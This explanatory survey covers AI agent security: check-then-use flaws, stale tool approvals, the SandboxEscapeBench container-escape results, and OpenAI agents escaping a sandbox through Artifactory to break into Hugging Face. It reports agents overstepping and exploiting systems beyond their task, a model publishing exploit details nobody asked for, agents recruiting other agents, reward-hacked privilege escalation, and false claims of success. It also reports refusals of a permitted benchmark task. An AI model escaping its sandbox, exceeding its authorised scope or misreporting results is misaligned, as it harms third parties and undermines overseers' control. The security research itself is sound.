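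Each task was labelled by hand, using the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo supplies. A task counted as vulnerable if an earlier call read some resource, such as a calendar or an inbox, and a later call assumed that the resource had not changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. The definition is broad, since it covers any change that could upset the plan, whether or not an attacker could cause it or would gain from it.

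Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model.

Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the agent sees it, either to discourage plans that check first and act later or to tell the agent to recheck the facts just before it acts. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong think the effect was small because the original requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools. Some requests also require a check before the action. If a user asks for a meeting at a time when everyone is free, the agent has to look at the calendars first, however the request is worded.

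State integrity monitoring tries to detect the problem as it happens. GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and marks every ordered pair that could form a check followed by a dependent use. A monitor then follows the agent's calls and stops the agent before it completes a marked pair. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own data, a result the paper's abstract calls "detection accuracy", and 14% of those in the plans the agent actually produced. A second measure, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.62 for AgentDojo's sequences and 0.57 for the agent's plans. The monitor had information about what each tool could do but not about what the user wanted, so it often couldn't determine whether the second call depended on the first.

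The tool fuser combines a marked pair into one tool, so the second step runs without a model turn in between. This cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. The paper describes the fused steps as atomic, meaning that nothing can come between them, but the remaining gap is still more than ten thousand times longer than the narrow gaps that Watson exploited in system call wrappers. Fusing is also unsuitable when the model has to read the first result to decide whether the second step is a good idea, because it removes that check.

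With all three in use, the average gap shrank by 95%, and the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from roughly eight runs to five, which could easily be chance, particularly with a model whose plans vary from one attempt to the next.

Lilienthal and Hong also don't explain why the starting figure was as low as 12% when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. The 12% may count only what the monitor detected, since 12% of 66 plans and 14% of 55 plans are both about eight. If so, the combined defence may have left most of the vulnerable runs untouched.

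The study tested only one model, from 2024, and recorded opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. A newer model might plan differently, but it would still take time to respond, and most of the 56 vulnerable tasks would still require it to check before acting. The finding that gaps between check and use are common is therefore more reliable than any of the figures for the countermeasures.

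### Web pages that changed before the click

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, looked at a shorter stretch of the same loop, between an agent's view of a web page and its next click. They give a precise condition for the bug. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks and s₂ its state when the agent acts. For an action a, let Bind(a, s) be the button, link or value that a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

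s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

A page can change all the time without meeting the second part of the condition, which is met only when a change makes the same click do something different.

The tests used nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In some cases the layout changed, so that a subscription button appeared where the agent was about to click. In others only a value changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had checked it against a $600 limit. In the rest, something expired before the agent used it, such as a one-time password.

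Of ten open-source agents tested, including demonstration programs from Anthropic and OpenAI, seven failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, withstood the five cases with layout changes but failed the remaining nine.

Those three agents choose a particular element in the page's code, while most of the others click at a position on the screen. If the chosen element moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the click usually fails. An agent that clicks at a position hits whatever is there. The difference is much like that between keeping a file open and looking up its name again. How the agent reads the page matters less. Midscene reads the page's code but clicks by position, and it failed everywhere. Choosing an element doesn't help when the price changes, because the agent still clicks the intended button but buys at the new price.

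Expiry fits least well with the other cases. An agent that takes too long to enter a password normally has to try again, though a page could exploit this to keep the agent retrying forever. The study scored only whether the agent's action missed its intended meaning, not what an attacker might do next.

Jiang and colleagues' defence has the browser record changes to the page while the model generates its next action. Immediately before the action, the software checks the record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and notifies the user. They added this to OpenAI's demonstration agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if even one run went wrong. Every case failed without the defence and none failed with it, and it added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A warning in the agent's instructions to watch for page updates made no difference,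 since the model cannot account for a change that happens after its last view of the page. This fits with the poor result of prompt rewriting in TOCTOU-Bench.

About 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of thinking before. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't predict when this gap would come, because thinking time varies. This is plausible for a web page, because a change made too early cancels the click. It would be a poor argument for code inside a sandbox, because that code can keep trying, as Snyk's result with OpenClaw showed.

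The defence also stops for harmless changes. The researchers tried to make it ignore cosmetic ones, but acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts of ordinary pages would still cause unnecessary alerts. They would like browsers to let an agent briefly freeze part of a page, or submit a click that takes effect only if a given condition still holds.

### Checking and acting in one step

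Databases already offer something like that last proposal. They can test a condition and make a change as one operation, so nothing can happen in between. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps with sixteen kinds of operation an agent might carry out on a company's computer systems, such as deleting a file or revoking someone's access.

In one set of scripted trials, another program altered the data at the worst possible moment. Software that made its own change without checking caused an unsafe result in 45.5% of trials, and so did software that checked first and then made the change as a separate step. Software that checked as part of the same operation caused no unsafe results under the conditions the researchers had defined.

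Safety also depended on whether the model or the surrounding software kept the record of what the agent had seen. Databases often number the versions of an entry, so a program can ask for a change only if the entry is still at, say, version 17. In one design, the model had to copy that number into its request. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the entry's new version, and the database accepted an unsafe change. Across three models, this design let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions. When the surrounding software stored the number instead, there were no unsafe changes.

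Some of the other models copied the number almost perfectly, and stronger models probably would too. But relying on the model to copy it is still the same design error as in Codex CLI, where the sandbox's boundary depended on a value the model supplied.

Zheng and colleagues also prompted the models to report their confidence in each action. These reports separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as random guessing, so an agent that paused only when its model reported low confidence would not have avoided the problem.

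### Approvals that never expired

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report a flaw they found in how Cursor handles MCP servers. A project can include a configuration file that names MCP servers and the commands that start them. Cursor asked the user to approve a server, but the approval stayed valid if somebody later changed the command, so an attacker could wait as long as they liked before changing it.

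An attacker could therefore get a harmless server approved and replace its command later. Check Point, the security company where the three researchers work, warns in its summary *CVE-2025-54136* that the new command would run every time the user opened the project. The attack didn't depend on winning a race condition or on a mistake by the user, who could have read the original request carefully and answered sensibly.

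The attacker needed a way to edit the file. The official description, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2025-54136*, mentions someone with permission to change the project's shared repository and someone who can write files on the user's machine. On a team, every colleague may have the first kind of access, as may anyone who steals a colleague's password. An agent that had read hostile instructions might have had the second. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives its severity as 7.2 and quotes Cursor's advisory, which describes the attack as changing an "already trusted" file.

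The case poses a problem for Anthropic's view that users who trust a folder accept responsibility for its contents. Users can judge only the files present when they are asked, and in a shared project the next update may add new ones.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found the same pattern in several areas that rarely cite one another: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". The pattern applies to permissions that outlast the job they were for, installed plugins, and MCP servers whose descriptions of their own tools a product reads once and then relies on. Rashidi suggests that checking again just before use, which researchers have studied for files and web pages, could also help with MCP servers.

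The survey also compares this pattern with two fixed flaws in Claude Code, but the comparison is less apt. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had said whether they trusted the project. Versions before 2.0.65 could send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, at the same stage. In both cases Claude Code acted before the user answered, so asking more often would not have helped.

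### When to ask again

The simplest fix for a stale approval is to ask the user again after every change. The argument against it is that an active project may change many times a day, so asking each time would interrupt almost every session. Vendors have good reason to worry about this, since users pay less attention to prompts as the number grows. Rashidi cites a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unlimited access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

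This argument is strong for projects as a whole but weaker for the file in Cursor's case. Developers probably change the list of programs an editor starts much less often than they change their code, and an extra question about that list would be easy to tolerate.

A compromise is to ask again only after a change to a file that can start a program or loosen the agent's restrictions. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar idea on their database, making 1,600 harmless changes for each type of check. A check for any change anywhere in the database blocked the action all 1,600 times. A check for a new version of the relevant entry still blocked it 80% of the time, because even adding an audit note creates a new version. A check of only the facts that made the action safe never blocked it.

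Across all the scripted trials, including those where stopping was right, the software completed its task safely in 74.4% of trials with the selective check, 38.1% with the version check and 29.0% with the broadest check. The checks blocked actions automatically in a database, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many questions a developer would see. They do show that much of the interruption can come from changes that don't matter.

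The selective check worked only if someone had listed the right facts. When the researchers added five hazards that were not on the list, the check missed all five. A list of sensitive files would have the same weakness. If Cursor had used its own lists of protected files to decide when to ask again, it would not have asked about the hook settings or the Git metadata in Pillar's tests.

Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO that issues temporary permissions and withdraws each one when its part of the task is finished. This limits the damage from a change that nobody thought to list. It suits a permission to edit one folder for an hour, but a developer may use the same MCP server every day for a year, and someone still has to decide which changes to that server justify asking for approval again.

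## What models can do when told to escape: SandboxEscapeBench

In most cases so far, a researcher found the flaw and the agent only carried out the steps. SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a model can find and use a weakness by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built it with a researcher from the University of Oxford and announced it in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks and adds results for models released soon afterwards.

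Each task puts a model in a container with a weakness that the researchers planted. The container runs in a virtual machine, which holds a file with a short secret text called the flag. The model can run commands in the container, usually with administrator rights inside it, and succeeds if it submits the flag. A model that escapes the container reaches only the virtual machine, not the computers that run the test.

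The prompt presents the model as a researcher helping an ethical security company, "permitted to do anything necessary to complete the challenge", and instructs it to escape from the container without identifying which weakness is present. Every result here belongs to one of the three grades of "unprompted", the one where somebody tells the agent to escape.

Four tasks concern Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers. Eight concern either the software that runs containers or settings that give a container too much access, and six concern the Linux kernel. One of the easiest tasks exposes Docker's control service to the container. Pillar Security found similar access from inside three coding agents' sandboxes.

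An expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5. Level 1 means an obvious configuration mistake that a security professional could exploit in under ten minutes, and level 5 means a sophisticated flaw that would take one or two hours. The time estimates don't rise steadily between those levels. Three level 3 tasks have the same estimate as the level 5 tasks, which is longer than the estimate for either level 4 task. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for each task were within two points of each other.

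### The first results

The researchers first tested nine models. Each had five tries at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per try.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each succeeding in 40% of tries on the seven level 3 tasks (margin of error 26% to 56%). No model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of its tries overall, which implies that it escaped every time at levels 1 and 2. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B at 16%.

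The success rate rose by a roughly constant amount each time the token budget grew tenfold, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. A model that fails with a small budget may therefore succeed with a larger one.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its tries, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. The transcripts suggest that GPT-5.2 was often unwilling to continue. It used the language of refusal in about 46% of its tries, often asking for proof of authorisation, and in 92% of its failures it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but unwillingness is a simpler explanation. The benchmark therefore measures willingness as well as ability, even though the prompt gives permission, and a model can score low even if it could have done more.

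The researchers also needed an automatic check for the flag, because some models reported escapes that had not happened. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt.

### Average success and success at least once

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 15 days after AISI announced the benchmark. It restricted the model to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on each of the 18 tasks, including those at levels 4 and 5.

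"At least once" is a generous standard when a model has five tries. If it has a chance p of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 0.5, this is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%. A model with a 50% chance of failing each attempt would still be more likely than not to solve all 18 tasks at least once.

Mythos Preview did considerably better, failing 14 of its 90 attempts, for an average success rate of 84%. The averages below are all calculated from the number of failures.

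| Model | Failed tries out of 90 | Failures in which the sandbox crashed | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 Pro may be too low, because errors in OpenAI's service cut short 11 of its attempts. It also had 11 failures without a crash, but the paper doesn't say whether these were the same attempts.

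To show how fast models improved, Marchand and colleagues compare Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier. They describe the 56% as a share of attempts, but elsewhere they give that share as 49%. The 56% may instead be the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, since 10 of 18 tasks is 56%. If so, the two percentages are comparable.

However, the newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the older ones. Opus 4.5 was still working when its tokens ran out, so it might have solved more with the larger budget. The model clearly mattered too, since Opus 4.6 failed more than twice as often as Mythos Preview on the same budget.

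### Agents that broke their own sandbox

The crashes in the table happened when the agent, while trying to escape, damaged the container or virtual machine so badly that it could no longer run commands. Marchand and colleagues found no such crashes in the original tests, probably because weaker models on shorter runs rarely reached the complicated attacks that cause them.

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with its sandbox crashing, so it escaped whenever the sandbox kept working. In half of those failures, the crash came within the first 16% of the model's allotted turns.

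The researchers sensibly count a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. If an attacker can quietly start again after each crash, the relevant figure for a defender is how often the agent succeeds at least once over several attempts. The average success rate is the better guide where a crash brings an engineer to look at the machine, since the agent may then get only one try.

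The crashes also make it unclear how much a larger token budget would help on the harder tasks. Success on those tasks stopped rising as the models used more tokens, but the researchers can't tell whether the models had reached the limit of their ability or had broken too many sandboxes.

When a crash left newer models unable to make progress, they tried to tell the evaluators what had happened, and some guessed at the flag. GPT-5.5 used refusal language in 36% of its attempts, mostly because it declined to continue in a sandbox that no longer worked, rather than out of caution about hacking.

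### Hints and unplanned routes

The researchers ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 again with a hint that revealed the weakness, to separate finding it from exploiting it. In the first 100,000 tokens, both models succeeded much sooner with the hint, which suggests that they had spent much of their early effort working out what was wrong with the container.

With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings when it searched without a hint, and that the hint made it narrow its search too soon.

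While the researchers were building the benchmark, models found four ways to reach the flag that the researchers hadn't intended. Two relied on default login details that the virtual machine software had left in place. In the other two, the model exploited a known kernel flaw other than the planted one. In one of these cases, Opus 4.5 had a ready-made program for the planted flaw but chose the other flaw after checking the kernel version.

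The researchers closed each route and checked the transcripts of successful escapes for others. The prompt allowed anything necessary, so these models were not breaking a rule. But the specialists who set up the containers were trying to leave exactly one opening, and they left others. A developer who spends an afternoon setting up a container for a coding agent is unlikely to do better.

### Limits of the benchmark

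Every planted weakness was already public, and those with CVE numbers date from 2016 to 2024. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* confirms that every successful breakout in the first round used a previously disclosed vulnerability. The models' training data probably included descriptions of many of these flaws. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, provides some evidence on whether models can escape through new flaws. Outside testers found that an early version was highly capable of escaping through known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date patches, it found no new way to escape.

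That result is reassuring about careful configuration, but it probably won't hold for long. The model was still improving as it approached the testers' token limit, so Anthropic treats the results as a minimum for what it can do. The same system card describes Mythos Preview finding previously unknown vulnerabilities in other software with little human guidance. When a model can do this, its failure to find a vulnerability in a particular sandbox is much weaker evidence of safety.

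The benchmark's containers were also undefended and unmonitored. The agent didn't need to be stealthy, and only its token budget limited how long it could run. The researchers ruled out attacking the virtual machine's own boundary and persuading the people running the test. But they used a simple agent without web search or lasting memory, so a better-equipped one might do better.

A benchmark for containers provides little evidence about stronger forms of isolation. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of software for isolating AI-written code, notes that no equivalent test of agents yet covers systems such as gVisor or Firecracker. gVisor puts an extra kernel-like layer between a program and the host, and Firecracker runs small virtual machines. Marchand and colleagues cite official British advice against relying on a container alone, but their tests don't measure how much the stronger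 systems would help.

SandboxEscapeBench also didn't test the permission layer of a coding product. The agent's commands went straight to the container's shell, with no deny rules or approval prompts. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would get past the path checks and prompts in Claude Code or Cursor. A model with a low score might still get past them, because an ordinary write through a symbolic link takes far less skill than a kernel exploit.

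The published SandboxEscapeBench scores only cover models up to spring 2026. Mythos Preview has already solved every task at least once, so later models can only improve on its average. Models' ability has continued to rise on other tests. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench.

These scores don't measure how inclined a model is to overstep, which OpenAI tested separately by giving models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third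 of cases. The two tests differ too much to rank the companies' models by them, but OpenAI's results show that a model can become better at exploiting flaws and less likely to overstep.

### An instructed escape with an unrequested ending

Anthropic's system card also describes a test in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview, already in use inside the company, did something nobody had asked for. Anthropic gave the model a secured computer, and a simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to send a message to the researcher running the test.

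The computer was supposed to reach only a few chosen online services. The model developed what Anthropic calls a "moderately sophisticated" multi-step exploit, gained broad access to the internet, and notified the researcher as requested, in an email the researcher did not expect.

The model then posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but technically public. Anthropic calls this a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success". The posts themselves could have done harm, since anyone who found them could have learned about a weakness in Anthropic's sandbox.

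The user had asked for the escape and the email, so only the posting is evidence about what the model does without being told. The entry in the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms and near misses, likewise covers the posting and explicitly excludes the escape and the email.

It is hard to tell exactly why the model posted the details, because Anthropic doesn't reproduce the full instructions. A model told to prove that it can get a message out might take publishing the details as further proof, which would be a reckless reading of the task. Anthropic thinks that in this and similar incidents the model was pursuing the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Still, a person given the same assignment would be expected to know that a security test does not include publishing the exploit.

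The model did not fully escape Anthropic's control. The sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic reports that the model showed no ability to reach its weights or any internal systems during the test.

The escape doesn't necessarily contradict the outside testers' failure to find a new way out of a well-configured sandbox. This test involved a restriction on network access, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the exploit used a new flaw, a known one or a configuration mistake. But the company had meant the restriction to hold, and the model got past it even though nobody had planted a weakness for it to find.

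## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, though nobody had told them to. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out the most its models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for work with other agents, and never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

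The agents worked in containers with no direct internet connection, but they had to install software packages. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads packages from public sources and stores them. Many agents shared this service, which had internet access.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent with a spreadsheet task tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
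| 26 May | Other agents succeed |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents brings Artifactory down; OpenAI investigates, rebuilds it and resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | An agent starts to attack Artifactory's store of container images |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
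| 13 July | Agents run their own code on Artifactory |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity; it finds the connection to Hugging Face and makes it public |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

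OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### A service that fetched for agents

Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages. The agents found ways to make it send requests to addresses they chose and return the responses. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. It made Artifactory a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, because Artifactory used its own internet access on the agents' behalf.

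On 9 July, an agent that had already taken full control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory. A control that checks only which machine opens a connection cannot distinguish a package download from an unauthorized request that an agent sends through the same machine.

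OpenAI (2026) gave a different impression in its first disclosure, on 21 July. In that account, the agents exploited Artifactory and then moved from machine to machine inside the research network until they reached one with internet access. The August report describes Artifactory itself as the main way out. Stronger isolation between machines would be the obvious repair under the first account, but it helps little under the second while a shared service still carries requests between them.

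OpenAI had tried to close this route after the outage by blocking the parts of Artifactory known to be vulnerable and limiting the kinds of request agents could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but about 35 hours later agents got through another way. Garfinkel's team had the same problem with the Janus sandbox.

JFrog's table of security advisories suggests how many such routes there were. It has six entries for flaws that could make Artifactory send requests it shouldn't, four from 27 July and two from 25 August. Five each concern a different kind of package source, so fixing the address check for one would not necessarily fix it for the others. The table doesn't link any of the flaws to the incident.

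### One request with two readings

The second flaw, CVE-2026-66384, was in how Artifactory stored container images, the packaged file systems from which containers start. When someone requests an image from an outside source, Artifactory must determine where to download it from and what name to store the copy under.

For a request r, let F(r) be the image that Artifactory downloads and C(r) the image whose name it puts on the stored copy. Anyone who later asks for an image by name can rely on the store only if

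C(r) = F(r) for every request r

An agent running the internal research model found a request that Artifactory interpreted one way when it contacted the outside source and another way when it determined where to store the copy. Artifactory downloaded an image that the agent controlled and stored it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a related set of security tests.

Two parts of one program interpreted the same request differently. The text of the request did not change, unlike in Watson's attacks on wrappers, so the agent did not have to win a race. The usual defence is to work out the standard name once and use that result for both the download and the copy.

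The agent substituted the image so that the machine it was supposed to attack would start from it, which would have given the agent control of that machine and let it complete the task. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any machine downloaded the false image from Artifactory or ran it. The company also says this attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

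JFrog describes the same flaw as one that lets a logged-in user write data outside the intended part of the image store, and rates its severity as medium. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384*, a page from a company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists a score of 5.3 and classifies the flaw as path traversal. That label is accurate about where the data went but not very informative about the consequence. In most path traversal cases among coding agents, the danger was that the agent could reach a private file, but here the misplaced data took over a name that other machines trusted and would run without further checks.

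SOCRadar's timeline also shows that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August. The day before, OpenAI had described its agents' use of the flaw, so CISA may have listed it because of this incident, though the timeline doesn't give a reason.

### Content processed before it was verified

On 13 July, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory handled Ruby packages. Artifactory unpacked a package's nested contents into working parts of a running program without a sandbox and before verifying that this was safe. The agents used this flaw to run their own code on the service and take administrator control of it.

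The use came before the check, so even an accurate check could not have prevented it. Strictly speaking, this isn't a time-of-check bug, because nothing changed between a check and a later use. Early versions of Claude Code had a similar flaw with projects that the user had not yet trusted.

The mistake is easy to make because software often has to open something to inspect it. A developer can reduce the risk by first checking whatever can be checked without opening the package, such as who supplied it, and then doing the rest of the inspection in a process that has no privileges useful to an attacker. Artifactory inspected the package in the same process that served its other users.

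JFrog's entries for 27 July include a high-severity weakness in package handling, CVE-2026-65617, that matches this description. JFrog doesn't say whether it is the flaw the agents used.

The agents used only the first of the three flaws to reach Hugging Face. They had already been inside its systems for two days when they exploited the third.

### What JFrog has confirmed

On 27 July, JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI's models had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory that could give unintended internet access. OpenAI named Artifactory publicly the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported that JFrog had confirmed fixing the flaw. JFrog has repaired its own cloud service, but customers who run Artifactory themselves, as OpenAI did, have to install the new versions.

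The number of flaws the models found is unclear. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports that JFrog credited them with nine. JFrog's statement gives no number, and its table lists 13 entries for 27 July without naming who found each one.

The table shows that JFrog published 43 advisories for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026, once people and models started looking hard at the software. It had published one in the almost two years before that. The flaws had presumably been there for some time, so the short list of earlier advisories was a poor guide to how safe the service was.

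JFrog also estimated that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours of computing (GPUs are the chips that AI models run on). Few attackers could afford that today, but much of that computing went into finding the flaws, and exploiting a known flaw takes far less. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of Artifactory's containers by adapting a published attack on a recent Linux kernel flaw. SandboxEscapeBench measures this kind of escape.

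### How unprompted it was

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour independently. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to METR, the ExploitGym instructions made clear that an agent should attack its target only through one specified vulnerability, and stated that any other approach would fail.

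Nobody told the agents to leave the sandbox, and their instructions ruled out much milder shortcuts than the ones they took. By the definition used here, the escape was unprompted. The case is still awkward because the task was to break into something. A model with instructions to attack one machine and fewer safeguards than usual may be more likely to treat the next machine as part of the exercise.

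METR found many passages in which agents recognised that they were acting outside their task, which counts against the idea that they simply misunderstood it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. Some agents declined to take part, and a few limited what they did, but ethical doubts rarely changed an agent's behaviour. An automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

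The early agents found the way out on their own, while many later ones joined after reading requests from other agents. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that a direct assignment from another agent was one of the reasons 25 of them joined. Those 25 resemble victims of prompt injection more than a model that decides by itself to break the rules.

The spreadsheet run of 8 May is a clearer case, although it had much smaller consequences. An agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet for a task that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not get because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent reasoned for a long time about how to finish, then tried unsuccessfully to make Artifactory fetch the files from the internet.

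That task didn't suggest hacking, so it can't explain why the model tried it. The case comes closest to the grade in which the task doesn't mention the boundary. OpenAI doesn't reproduce the prompt or the agent's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the agent understood the missing connection as a rule or as a fault to work around. METR could not settle this because its investigation didn't cover the events of May.

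OpenAI found another example during training, in a task unrelated to cybersecurity. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time of last update, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used the browser to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. Like the deputies that Pillar Security found around coding agents, the browser had far more authority than its job required. The agent received a reward for completing the task, which would have made similar behaviour more likely later.

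### OpenAI's evidence on causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, names impossible-looking tasks as a key driver. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198.

If each task counts once, the agents discussed at most 198 ÷ 0.93, or about 213, tasks. At most 15 of those were among the 700 tasks that some model had solved, which is about 2% of the 700. Agents evidently needed little help with tasks that models could solve.

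The number of tasks that were never solved may differ from the number that are impossible. METR reports an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's smaller number may be partly due to its scoring, which accepted a correct answer without checking how the agent had obtained it, so models could have "solved" some impossible tasks by another route.

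The link with difficulty has a second explanation. An agent with a hard task works longer, so it has more time to explore and come across a flaw. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to get involved. Running the same test without the unsolved tasks would help separate the effect of frustration from that of opportunity.

OpenAI used automated monitors to review the models' written reasoning from earlier training runs. In one run that contributed to the internal research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The agent received a reward in some of these episodes, so training reinforced the probing. OpenAI had improved the monitors after it knew what to look for, which could affect the overall count, but a monitor that stayed the same throughout would not by itself produce a rise. OpenAI says only that this trend "may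 have contributed" to the later behaviour, which is a fair reading of evidence from one run.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while it works on ExploitGym. In the research setup, the model had only light, generic instructions. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products.

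OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary in the detailed part of its technical report, but gives the same figure without that warning elsewhere in the report and in the summary. It also attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup in some places and to Codex's in another. Neither document gives the starting rate, the number of runs or the separate effects of the software and the instructions. The phrase "can fall" may describe the best result rather than the typical one.

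OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and METR counted about 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Even a reliable hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, which is still a problem because a single agent that finds a way out can be enough. The comparison is rough, since fewer agents would also have had fewer discoveries to build on.

In Codex, another model can review actions that need extra permission before the agent carries them out. OpenAI applied this reviewer to records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI calls this result preliminary too, but doesn't use that word for the counts of unsolved tasks or the rise in probing during training.

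### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that the agents were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. But METR concluded that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the test's scoring worked. Many were already sure that their task was impossible, and wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability.

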